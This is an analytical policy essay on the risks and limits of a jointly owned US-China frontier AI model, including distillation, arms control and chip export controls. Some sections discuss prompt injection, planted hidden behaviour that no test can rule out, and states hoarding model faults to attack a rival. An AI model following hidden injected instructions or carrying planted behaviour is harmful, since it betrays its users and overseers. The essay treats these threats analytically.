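Anthropic's account of the distillation campaigns is also good evidence of how much an operator can learn about its users. Using technical details attached to requests, Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It caught MiniMax collecting training data for an unreleased model. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic there within 24 hours. These companies were trying to hide, so a partner's defence ministry logged in under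 its own name would be far easier to monitor.

An operator can also change the answers a model gives. The American agencies advised companies to subtly alter their output for suspected distillers without informing those users, and The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and never find out. The host of a joint model could do the same to its partner, which would be much harder to notice than a loss of access.

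Protecting the weights from theft can make it harder to keep queries private. If all the weights and chips stay in one country, a partner elsewhere will find it hard to copy the model, but the host can read that partner's queries. Each country could keep its queries private by running its own copy, but it could then do what it likes with the weights.

### Knowing where the system breaks

Every model fails on some inputs. Certain wording may get around its refusals, or it may follow instructions that someone has hidden in a document, which is called *prompt injection*. The engineers who train and test the joint model will know many such faults. If one country keeps a few of them secret, it could use them to attack the other once that country's tax office and power grid depend on the model. The victim might mistake the attack for an ordinary malfunction.

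Outsiders already look for these faults. According to The Next Web, the agencies accuse MiniMax of trying prompt injection against Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. MiniMax had to work through accounts that Anthropic could close, but a partner with the weights could test millions of inputs unobserved on its own machines and save the few that worked.

There is no public case of a state keeping faults in a shared AI model secret so that it could use them later. The concern comes from ordinary software, where intelligence agencies sometimes do this. Both countries would run models with the same base, so a partner that used a fault would risk revealing it to the other. That risk would probably deter both to some extent, but it would protect them unequally, because the country that relied more on the model would have more to lose.

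### What a joint lab adds to the present danger

All the distillation that Washington complains about happened without any joint project, and Anthropic doesn't even sell access to Claude in China. American companies can also already read many Chinese developers' queries. Because considerable information already leaks in both directions, it is fair to compare the leaks from joint ownership with today's.

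A jointly built model may carry less risk of hidden behaviour than the Chinese models that some Americans already use. By early September, Chinese models had been used more than American ones for 19 weeks in a row on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, according to figures that Chen and Li cite. OpenRouter is only part of the market, but its American customers are using models whose training no American supervised. In a joint lab, American engineers could examine the training data and keep a record of every run. The joint model would therefore be safer for a start-up that would otherwise choose a Chinese one, but it would be a new risk for the Pentagon, which presumably wouldn't use a Chinese model.

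Joint staff would also see things that outsiders can't, as Veerman did in Amsterdam. His warning had little effect because his superiors were slow to act. In a joint lab, the suspect's government might have a vote on whether to investigate.

Goldstein and Salib even welcome some leakage. They compare the lab to Silicon Valley house parties, where engineers from competing companies swap ideas. They write that such leaks are a bug between companies, but that "leaks are a feature" between rivals who need to advance together. This answers the worry about know-how well as long as both countries learn the same things and the joint lab stays ahead, but it fails once one country uses what it has learned to build something better at home. It also doesn't address planted behaviour, intercepted queries or hoarded faults, which do nothing for joint progress.

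Distillation is the most prominent complaint in Washington but one of the weaker objections to joint ownership, since it happens anyway and produces an inferior model. Hidden behaviour and undisclosed faults are more serious because a joint model would bring them into institutions that would never knowingly run a rival's software.

### How far each channel could be closed

The two countries could use technical means to close the query channel almost completely, with each running a separate copy of the model on its own chips. They could also make the weights much harder to copy through joint custody and limits on outgoing data, but they would then have to give up the separate copies.

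A contract would help most against distillation. Existing rules are weak, since distillation is not illegal in itself and American export controls don't cover it, as Osmonbekov (2026) reported in Fortune. A bill before Congress would create a public list of offenders and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Co-owners could agree on how much of the model's output each may use for training. Chinese developers might welcome a clear rule, since some have asked their industry regulator what counts as ordinary use of foreign models, according to The Straits Times. The partners could enforce such a limit only where both can see the logs, so it would be largely unenforceable if each ran its own copy.

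Hidden behaviour is harder to exclude. A shared record of the training data, further training on clean text and better detectors would all make planting it riskier, but no current test can prove that a model has none. A contract could also require each partner to report the faults it finds, though neither could prove that the other had withheld one.

Almost nothing can stop a partner from using the know-how its engineers gain on the shared model. A contract might forbid them to work on a national model after they go home, but their own government would have to enforce it, and that government would benefit if they broke it.

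## Why a ban on military use is hard to enforce

A ban on military use of the joint model would be hard to enforce because someone would have to tell military requests from peaceful ones, and with a frontier model the two can be identical. Writing the ban into the founding agreement would be easy, and treaties commonly include such clauses. If both armed forces kept away from the model, neither government would need to worry that it was paying for the other's weapons.

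### One request, two uses

The same request to the joint model can serve defence or attack, depending on what people later do with the answer outside the model. An engineer at a telephone company might give the model the software of a router, a machine that directs traffic through a network, and ask for any flaws that would let an outsider take control. If the model finds five, the engineer can report them to the manufacturer, which repairs them. An army officer who submitted the same software with the same question would get the same five flaws, and could use them to break into any foreign network that relies on that router.

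The lab could train the model to list flaws but refuse to write programs that exploit them. This would hamper defenders, who write such programs to prove that a flaw is real and to check that the repair works. The officer would lose less, because once he knows where the flaws are, he can ask a specialist or a weaker national model to write the attack.

If the lab shut out the armed forces altogether, they could not use the model to defend their own networks, and a contractor or university could still submit software on behalf of a military officer. The officer might not even need that help, because in both China and the United States a flaw found for defensive reasons can lawfully reach people who want to exploit it. Since September 2021, Chinese rules have required makers of network products to report flaws to the industry ministry within two days of learning about them. American agencies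 use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose a flaw they know of or keep it for spying or attack.

Automatic screening would help only a little. If the model received a million requests of this kind a day, 100 of them from people planning an attack, a filter that caught 99% of the attackers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 99 attackers and about 10,000 innocent engineers. Only about one flagged request in a hundred would be hostile. These accuracy figures are generous, since an attacker can copy an engineer's request word for word.

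None of these restrictions would bind a partner with its own copy of the weights. A breach of the ban would also be hard to prove. For example, a telephone company that discovers an intrusion may work out which flaw the attackers used, but not whether the joint model, another model or a person found that flaw.

### Two tests for controlling a technology

States have managed to limit other technologies with civilian uses, including ships, aircraft and nuclear plants. The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why AI is different in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. They consider two properties of a technology. *Distinguishability* is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from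 its civilian ones. If they can't, they have to inspect it closely to detect cheating. *Integration* is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use it. Wider use means that an inspector will see more unrelated secrets.

| | Can outsiders tell military from civilian use? | Who uses it? | What the theory predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | Yes | Armies, for many purposes; hardly any civilians | Limits are possible if inspections are restricted |
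| Enrichment plants | No | A few isolated nuclear sites | Limits are possible if inspections are thorough |
| Frontier models | No | Armies, companies and ministries of every kind | No limit that both sides could check and accept |

Inspectors can quickly tell a tank from a tractor by its armour and gun. But they might learn a great deal about the rest of the army by visiting a tank depot, so the 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe restricted when and where they could visit. An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make material for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. Governments tolerate this because the plant contains few secrets about anything else.

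Military use of a frontier model is hard to distinguish from civilian use, and both armies and civilian businesses would rely on the model. To detect violations, an inspector would have to see what people ask it and what they do with the answers. That access would also expose the workings of banks, power companies and army units. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination of indistinguishable uses and wide adoption the "dead zone" for arms control.

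A comparison of 24 technologies that states have turned into weapons or weapon platforms placed five in a "dead zone" for arms control by 2020: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology and space technology. Of these, only biotechnology produced an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, and it has no inspection system. The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons in the late 1970s show the difficulty. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems because a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. The Americans refused, but struggled to find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless.

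Five cases is a small sample, and political hostility could explain some of the failures. Vaynman and Volpe also left out technologies that merely improve other weapons, which is how they describe AI, so their conclusion about AI extends the theory beyond the cases they tested. Joint ownership would also change the problem, because Chinese engineers who had helped train the model wouldn't need to inspect it. They would still need to know how the American armed forces used it, though, and a defence ministry would guard that information more closely than the model itself.

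### What the two armed forces already do

A peaceful-use clause would come late, because military use is already routine. In July 2025 the Pentagon engaged Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop AI for national security missions (Albon, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, 2025). A year later its internal AI portal had nearly 1.7 million users (Kelley, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, 2026). At the end of August ChatGPT and xAI's Grok joined Google's Gemini on the portal (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). The Pentagon had approved ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

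Much military use of AI is paperwork. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a chatbot that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs, although it also describes an AI agent that cut one of the Army's cyber tasks from 100 hours to 15. A ban might exempt paperwork, but paperwork is hard to separate from other military work. Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom gives the example of an AI system with access to maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans. If asked which units will have trouble over the next 60 days, the system could produce an assessment of military weaknesses that none of the documents contains.

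In March 2026 the Pentagon was still using Anthropic's model Claude to support the bombing of Iran, according to a Washington Post report cited in The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul, in *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, cites an Al Jazeera report that American forces also used Claude in the January operation that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro.

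The evidence from China consists mostly of tenders, patents and research papers. In October 2025 Reuters reported finding a dozen tenders from People's Liberation Army bodies that year that mentioned DeepSeek, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. It also described a DeepSeek-powered vehicle from the state arms maker Norinco that could carry out combat-support missions by itself at 50 kilometres an hour. A tender shows only that a unit wanted to buy something, but anyone can download DeepSeek's models for free, so the army could use them without a contract or any public trace. Both companies that Goldstein and Salib suggest merging, OpenAI and DeepSeek, therefore already feature in their countries' military plans.

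The router example is also well within the reach of current models. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, reported that it had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network. The attack took 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos completed it in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-guarded target would be harder, but developers have released stronger models since. This ability is as useful to a telephone company testing its own network as to an army, so the lab couldn't simply leave it out of the model.

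### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Armed forces that rely on a model may refuse to let anyone else restrict how they use it. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon, worth up to $200 million, barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon insisted on using Claude for any lawful purpose, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Anthropic said that AI models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated people's rights. The Pentagon replied that private companies should not constrain military action, as The Daily Record's *Federal judge blocks Pentagon’s Anthropic blacklisting* (2026) reports.

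Anthropic held to its limits in February 2026, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply-chain risk" under two laws, which allowed the Pentagon to keep Claude out of military contracts.

Anthropic sued over both declarations. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that one was retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism and struck it down. She also found that the company had no backdoor access to models in national security systems, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other declaration, ABC News reported in *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

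The Washington court split two to one. It was interpreting a broader law, which covers risks from "any person" and not only from an adversary, so the majority didn't require bad intent. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), evidence of two incidents persuaded the majority. Claude had turned down questions from researchers working for a government agency, and Anthropic had complained that an operation under consideration would violate its terms of use. The majority also held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain operations even if the company never changed the model again, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

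On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can still exclude Claude. Civilian agencies are buying more of it under a discount agreement announced on 27 October, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

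If the ruling stands, the Pentagon would have an even better case for excluding a joint model, because Chinese engineers would have helped to train it and a council with Chinese members would decide what it refuses. American commanders might therefore obey a peaceful-use clause, since they wouldn't want the model anyway. They would use other frontier models instead, and their Chinese counterparts presumably would too, which would likely lead to an arms spiral. The clause would then keep the joint model out of war but wouldn't stop either military from using other AI. And if one of the military models overtook the joint model, the joint lab would lose the lead it depends on.

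### CERN and ITER

Two large scientific projects suggest that peaceful-use clauses can work. In 1953, twelve European states signed the convention that founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The convention bars CERN from work for military requirements and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, is a closer parallel to a jointly owned AI model because the United States, China and Russia all belong to it, along with the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. Their 2006 agreement allows members to use material, equipment and technology from the project only for peaceful purposes.

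CERN's clause governs what the laboratory works on, not what its members do with the results. Any defence ministry can read its papers. The members can accept this because findings such as the mass of the Higgs boson have no military use. Some early supporters of a European laboratory wanted it to have a nuclear reactor, but the founders chose to build particle accelerators and leave out reactors, which had military and commercial value.

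Governments made a similar choice in fusion. ITER will use magnets to hold extremely hot gas in place, a method with little application to weapons. Another method uses lasers to crush a small capsule of fuel, briefly creating conditions like those in a hydrogen bomb. The main American laser facility belongs to a nuclear weapons laboratory and helps to maintain the country's arsenal without test explosions. The United States shares the magnetic method with China and Russia through ITER but has kept the laser facility under national control. ITER still carries some risk because it will use tritium, a form of hydrogen that also increases the power of nuclear warheads, but a few kilograms of tritium in one place are much easier to account for than millions of answers from a model.

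CERN and ITER therefore owe their peaceful record mainly to the low military value of their work. Urenco is a better test of whether a ban on military use can work, because its centrifuges have obvious military value. The 1970 treaty between its three founding states forbids the company to produce weapons-grade uranium for nuclear weapons, and there is no public evidence that it ever has. But this ban was easier to enforce because inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and because the partners were allies. A joint AI lab's partners would not be allies, and inspectors would have no comparable way to measure a model's military use. ITER's agreement also does not restrict how members use technology they developed independently, and the United States and China would probably demand the same freedom for their own models.

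### The pledge to keep humans involved

The two governments have made one promise about military AI that goes beyond nuclear weapons. Bessent described it in two ways after the November summit in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version would require a person to take part in every drone strike, while the second might only require a person to order the campaign.

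TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained which operations count as major, how much a human must do, or how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be very difficult because a drone that waits for an officer's approval looks the same from outside as one that doesn't, and a software change can turn one into the other.

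Even the broader version would not restrict most military uses of AI. A model could search a thousand foreign networks for faulty routers, write the attack programs and rank the targets, as long as an officer approved the result. If it proposed 600 targets an hour, a single officer would have six seconds to review each. Either country could also fine-tune models for war and build them into any weapon. Bessent said that the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy.

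The 2024 understanding between Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons was narrower but better documented. According to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*, an official Chinese summary echoed the White House statement. The understanding did not provide for inspections either, but leaders have strong reasons not to let a machine start a nuclear war. They have less reason to keep people in smaller military decisions, because removing them can let an army fight faster.

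### The case for partial separation

The two countries might not need a perfect ban. They could run the joint model only on civilian computers, keep a record of its use that both can read, and leave military work to separate national models. Some separation like this already exists. Anthropic supplies the US government with a distinct version of Claude called ClaudeGov, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

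Companies have also found it easier to forbid particular uses than to exclude the military. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But such promises are hard to check, even for Americans. The Intercept had to sue for records of the Pentagon's dealings with the four AI companies, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026). Chinese and American partners could hardly expect more openness from each other's militaries.

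Shared records would expose a careless army, such as one that submitted the software of every router on the market from a single account. An army that spread its requests across civilian companies would be much harder to spot. To find it, the partners would have to read the requests themselves, including a water company's pump code and a grid company's list of weak points. A record that exposed more military use would therefore also show each country more of the other's civilian secrets.

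Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", a small group of leading states and companies that would make military AI easy to recognise instead of banning it. Members would have to give their military systems features that civilian ones lack, such as a digital watermark, special chips, isolated networks or reasoning that people can audit. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments are large customers and could refuse to buy from non-members.

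Rocketry posed a similar problem in the early 1960s, when the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft, so American analysts had trouble telling the two programmes apart. Both superpowers later moved their missiles into underground silos to protect them from attack, while space rockets stayed on open launch pads. By the 1970s each side could recognise the other's missiles from a distance, and they agreed to limit them without inspections on the ground. Neither had built the silos to help arms control, but governments could perhaps deliberately make military AI easier to tell from civilian AI.

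But a state that left its missiles on open pads to disguise them would expose them to attack, whereas a state that leaves the watermark off a military model loses nothing. The watermark would identify honest members' military models, but its absence wouldn't prove that a model was civilian. Vaynman and Volpe rely on audits to expose cheats, which again risks showing an inspector too much.

They also accept that the cartel could work only if a secret lead would be short and cheating would bring little advantage. Goldstein and Salib, however, want joint ownership because they fear that a lead in AI could be decisive. If they are right, the temptation to cheat would probably be too strong for a cartel to contain. Otherwise, the two countries could tolerate some hidden military use but would have much less reason to own a model together.

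## How each side's weapons justify the other's

Even if the two countries kept the joint model out of their arsenals, their armed forces would keep building AI weapons with their own models. Each government would call its weapons defensive, and might well mean it. American generals could order ten thousand armed drones only to protect Taiwan from invasion. Chinese generals could see how many drones there were but not what they were for, so they would order more of their own. The Americans would then conclude that their original order had been justified.

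The political scientist John Herz named this problem the *security dilemma* in 1950. In *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*, he traced it to any situation in which groups live side by side with no higher authority over them. Each group has to protect itself, and whatever it acquires for protection alarms its neighbours, who then arm as well. Charles Glaser explains in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that even states with fully compatible goals can end up competing or at war as a result.

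A joint lab wouldn't supply the missing authority. Its council would govern one model and have no say over either country's armed forces.

### Attack, defence and telling them apart

The security dilemma is worse at some times than at others. *Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) attributes this to two variables, which depend on geography and technology. The first is whether attack or defence has the advantage. If a state must spend three dollars on defence to cancel each dollar its rival spends on attack, it will feel unsafe however peaceful the rival seems. The second is whether other states can tell offensive arms from defensive ones. A fixed coastal gun is useful only for defence, but a tank can be used to hold a border or to cross it. Combining the two variables gives four possible worlds.

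| | Outsiders can tell offensive from defensive arms | Outsiders can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack has the advantage** | Aggression is tempting, but an aggressor's purchases give others some warning | The most dangerous world: arming for safety looks like arming for attack, and striking first may pay |
| **Defence has the advantage** | The safest world: states can buy protection that threatens nobody | States alarm each other, but modest forces are enough for safety, so arms races tend to slow down |

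Outsiders already struggle to tell whether a model is being used for military or civilian purposes. Telling whether an AI weapon is meant for attack or defence is probably even harder, because a military system can usually do both. A drone that shoots down other drones over Shanghai could also attack a ship. Sensors that find submarines can guard a coast or threaten the submarines a rival relies on to deter a nuclear attack.

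It is less clear whether AI will favour attack or defence. A router manufacturer can issue a repair for a flaw to every customer at once, which favours defence. But if telephone companies take 90 days to install it, an attacker who has found the same flaw can use it in the meantime. The balance therefore depends heavily on how fast ordinary companies update their equipment, and it may well differ between cyberattacks, drones and submarines. Governments' beliefs about the balance also matter. In 1914 most European general staffs planned for a quick attack because they thought it would win, although trenches and machine guns soon proved them wrong.

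A few AI projects are visibly defensive. In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) suggest that the US government pay to repair faults in open-source software on a large scale. This would be about as close as AI gets to a purely defensive weapon, because Chinese companies use much of the same software and would be safer too, and Beijing could read every repair for itself.

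### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis gave the name *spiral model* to the process that Herz described. States that want only security frighten each other into arming, and each new weapon confirms the other side's fears. On this view, threats make matters worse, and a state should reassure its rival, for example through visible restraint.

In a 1976 book he had contrasted this with a *deterrence model*, in which the rival wants to expand and is looking for weakness. In this model restraint is dangerous because the rival reads it as a lack of resolve and asks for more, so a state should build up its forces and make its threats believable. People who favour the spiral model tend to cite the outbreak of war in 1914, while those who favour deterrence tend to cite the attempts to appease Hitler in the 1930s.

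The two models lead to opposite conclusions about almost every AI policy. The spiral model predicts that if the United States refuses to sell China advanced chips, Beijing will feel threatened and work harder on its own. The deterrence model predicts that selling the chips would arm an opponent and teach it that pressure works. The models also conflict over joint ownership, which would strongly reassure China if it is acting out of fear but strengthen a rival if it is acting out of ambition.

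It would help to know which model fits, but both predict much of the same behaviour. China would build AI weapons whether it was frightened or ambitious. Governments are also poor judges of each other's motives. American officials know they don't intend to attack China and easily assume that Chinese officials know this too, so they conclude that China must be arming for some reason other than fear. Chinese officials can make the same mistake about the United States.

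A state can also be both frightened and ambitious. Beijing wants to bring Taiwan under its control and Washington sells Taiwan weapons, so their goals conflict there however well they understand each other. Reassurance might remove the part of the rivalry that comes from fear, but it wouldn't resolve the conflict over Taiwan.

### An illustrative example

Two states each decide whether to build AI weapons or abstain. The table shows how much one state values each outcome, using invented numbers to illustrate the reasoning. The other state's values are the same with the roles reversed.

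| | Rival abstains | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **State abstains** | 4 | 0 |
| **State builds** | 3 | 2 |

If both states abstain, they save the money and have nothing to fear, so each gets 4. If both build, each gets 2. A state that builds alone has an advantage but has to pay for it and live next to a resentful neighbour, so it gets 3. The state that abstained gets 0.

If the rival abstains with probability *p*, abstaining is worth 4*p* on average, and building is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Abstaining is better only if 4*p* is greater than *p* + 2, which means *p* is greater than 2/3.

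Suppose a government is 60% confident that its rival will abstain. Abstaining is then worth 2.4 and building is worth 2.6, so it builds, even though it thinks the rival is probably peaceful and would prefer that nobody had the weapons. The rival may make the same calculation, see that the first government is only 60% confident, and build as well. Both states want to cooperate and fail only because they lack confidence in each other. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but may each run off after a hare if they doubt the others.

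If the lone builder's payoff rises from 3 to 5, building is worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which is more than 4*p* whatever the probability. Even a state that is certain its rival will abstain does better by building, because 5 is more than 4. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust doesn't help. The states would have to change the payoffs, perhaps by making a secret programme so likely to be discovered that it isn't worth starting.

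Jervis listed the conditions that favour cooperation, and in the stag hunt it is easy to see how much each one matters. Any of these changes, by a single point, lowers the confidence a state needs from two-thirds to a half:

- The lone abstainer gets 1 instead of 0, for instance because its defences hold.
- The lone builder gets 2 instead of 3, because its weapons gain it less.
- Mutual restraint is worth 5 instead of 4.
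- Mutual building is worth 1 instead of 2, because the arms race is more expensive or more likely to end in war.

The last is slightly perverse, since it means that a nastier arms race makes restraint easier to choose.

Much of the dispute over AI is about which game the two countries are in. People who think a lead in AI could be decisive will put the lone builder's payoff at 5 or more, while those who expect every lead to disappear within months will put it nearer 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's adjusted values for an AI race make racing and holding back equally good when the rival holds back, which is exactly the border between the two games. A small change in the estimated value of a lead would therefore turn one game into the other.

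The two states may also have different payoffs. If building alone is worth 5 to China but only 3 to the United States, China will build. If the United States knows this, it will build too, because it gets 2 by building and 0 by holding back. The United States would also build if it wrongly believed China's payoff was 5, and both countries would then lose the mutual restraint they preferred.

### What equal access would change

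If both countries had the joint model and enough inference compute to run it at the same scale, neither would have to fear that the other's model was much better, provided neither was hiding a better one. Whether this would slow the rest of the arms race is debatable.

A jointly owned model might slow the arms race by reducing the advantage a state gains from building AI weapons while its rival abstains, since the rival could use an equally good model to repair its routers and strengthen its networks. That could lower the lone builder's payoff from 5 to 3 and raise the abstainer's from 0 to 1. With those payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, and a state needs to be only 50% confident that its rival will abstain to justify abstaining itself.

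Equal access would also reduce guesswork. A defence ministry that doesn't know what its rival's best model can do has to plan for something close to the worst case. If it used the same model every day, it would know the model's abilities and limits fairly well, and could stop planning for the more far-fetched threats.

One argument is that sharing a model would only shift the arms race to the other things weapons need. Drones need factories, motors and batteries. Cyber units need experienced officers and secret access to foreign networks, and submarine hunters need satellites and underwater microphones. All three need military data for fine-tuning. If two navies have the same model but one has twenty years of recordings of the other's submarines, that navy will find the other first. Neither country would put such data into a shared lab. Once their models were equal, both would have more reason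 to spend on anything else that could give them an advantage.

The joint model would also make those purchases more worthwhile, since a good model would make each drone or sensor more capable. And each general staff would know for certain that the other had access to one of the best models in the world.

Some arms control treaties have shifted competition to whatever they left unlimited. In 1922 the five main naval powers capped their fleets of battleships and aircraft carriers. They limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, and several of them were soon competing to build cruisers of the maximum size. Fifty years later, the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of missile launchers and then fitted more warheads to each missile.

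But an arms race that shifts to another area can still become less dangerous. Cruisers were cheaper than battleships, and in 1930 Britain, Japan and the United States agreed to limit them too. A race in drones would be easier to monitor than a race in models, because satellites can photograph factories and airfields but not a model's weights. Competition in cyber units and military data would be no easier to monitor than competition in models. Joint ownership would therefore probably reduce the fear of a sudden leap in AI, do little about the weapons themselves, and push some of the competition into areas that are just as hard to monitor.

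### Chip controls as action and reaction

The best-documented retaliation between the two countries over AI concerns chips and the minerals that go into them. The table's American entries come mostly from The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, an essay critical of the controls, and its Chinese entries from Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, and Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

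| Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to mid-2024 | Imposes and then widens controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment | Restricts exports of gallium and germanium; sets up a $47.5 billion chip fund |
| December 2024 | Widens the controls again | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025 | Announces worldwide tariffs; stops sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market | Restricts seven rare earth elements |
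| October and November 2025 | Agrees to a trade truce | Broadens its rare earth restrictions, then suspends many of its measures under the truce |
| December 2025 | Permits sales of the more powerful H200 | |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad | Threatens countermeasures, then extends the pause in its minerals ban |

The rule that Washington issued on 16 November 2026 closes a gap in the earlier controls. Chinese companies that couldn't import advanced chips could still rent them abroad, for example in Malaysia. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit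 at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips. That many chips could run perhaps 50 to 90 copies of a trillion-weight model, but they are far too few to train a frontier model. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil.

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

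Both governments described their positions as defensive. The U.S. Commerce Department wanted to stop foreign actors from using American technology to threaten national security, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). China's foreign ministry called the U.S. chip restrictions "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures to protect Chinese sovereignty and security if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). These statements are consistent with a spiral, but an aggressor would presumably say something similar.

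Beijing's next move fits the spiral model less well. It could have retaliated by letting its pause in the minerals ban expire on 27 November, but it extended the pause to 27 January 2027. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the commerce ministry, told The Straits Times that China was being patient while Washington decided what it wanted, but still had "many options". The extension may only postpone retaliation. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, so Beijing will have to renew or drop the pause about three weeks before that period ends. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund pointed out to Voice of America that China still forbids exports of the minerals to American military users, which is the part most relevant to weapons.

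China may be preparing other retaliation. *China-Risiko* (2026), an article on a German investment site, reports that American departments warned companies in early December about six new Chinese decrees, one of which could let Chinese parties challenge foreign rights in chip designs. The article does not show that China wrote the decrees in response to the chip rule.

The American rule doesn't look like a simple reaction to China, either. It followed reports that the Commerce Department had ignored chip smuggling, and *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), a news report carried by bdnews24, describes the department as scrambling to show that it was cracking down. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over an affair with an alleged Chinese spy, though he was back a week after the rule appeared. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access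 to AI chips*, Chen Hong of East China Normal University blamed domestic pressure and a power struggle between departments. Global Times is a state newspaper, but the American account partly supports him, because the Commerce Department said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written its rule.

Washington has also loosened its controls. Between December 2025 and May 2026 it approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026). A government caught in a pure spiral of fear would be unlikely to do that. Supporters of the deterrence model can point out that later, in October, a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought H200s despite being on an American blacklist.

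Over the longer term, the controls may have strengthened the Chinese chip industry they were meant to hold back. *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* (Kulacki, 2025) mentions analysts who believe this. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (2026) expect the newest restrictions to speed up the switch to Chinese chips. The same article reports that SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, raised its monthly capacity by about 10% in a year, to 1.12 million wafers. But most of this growth might have happened without the controls, and China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. Brundage and Werner think the controls have slowed China's progress overall but have also led its engineers to learn how to do more with fewer chips.

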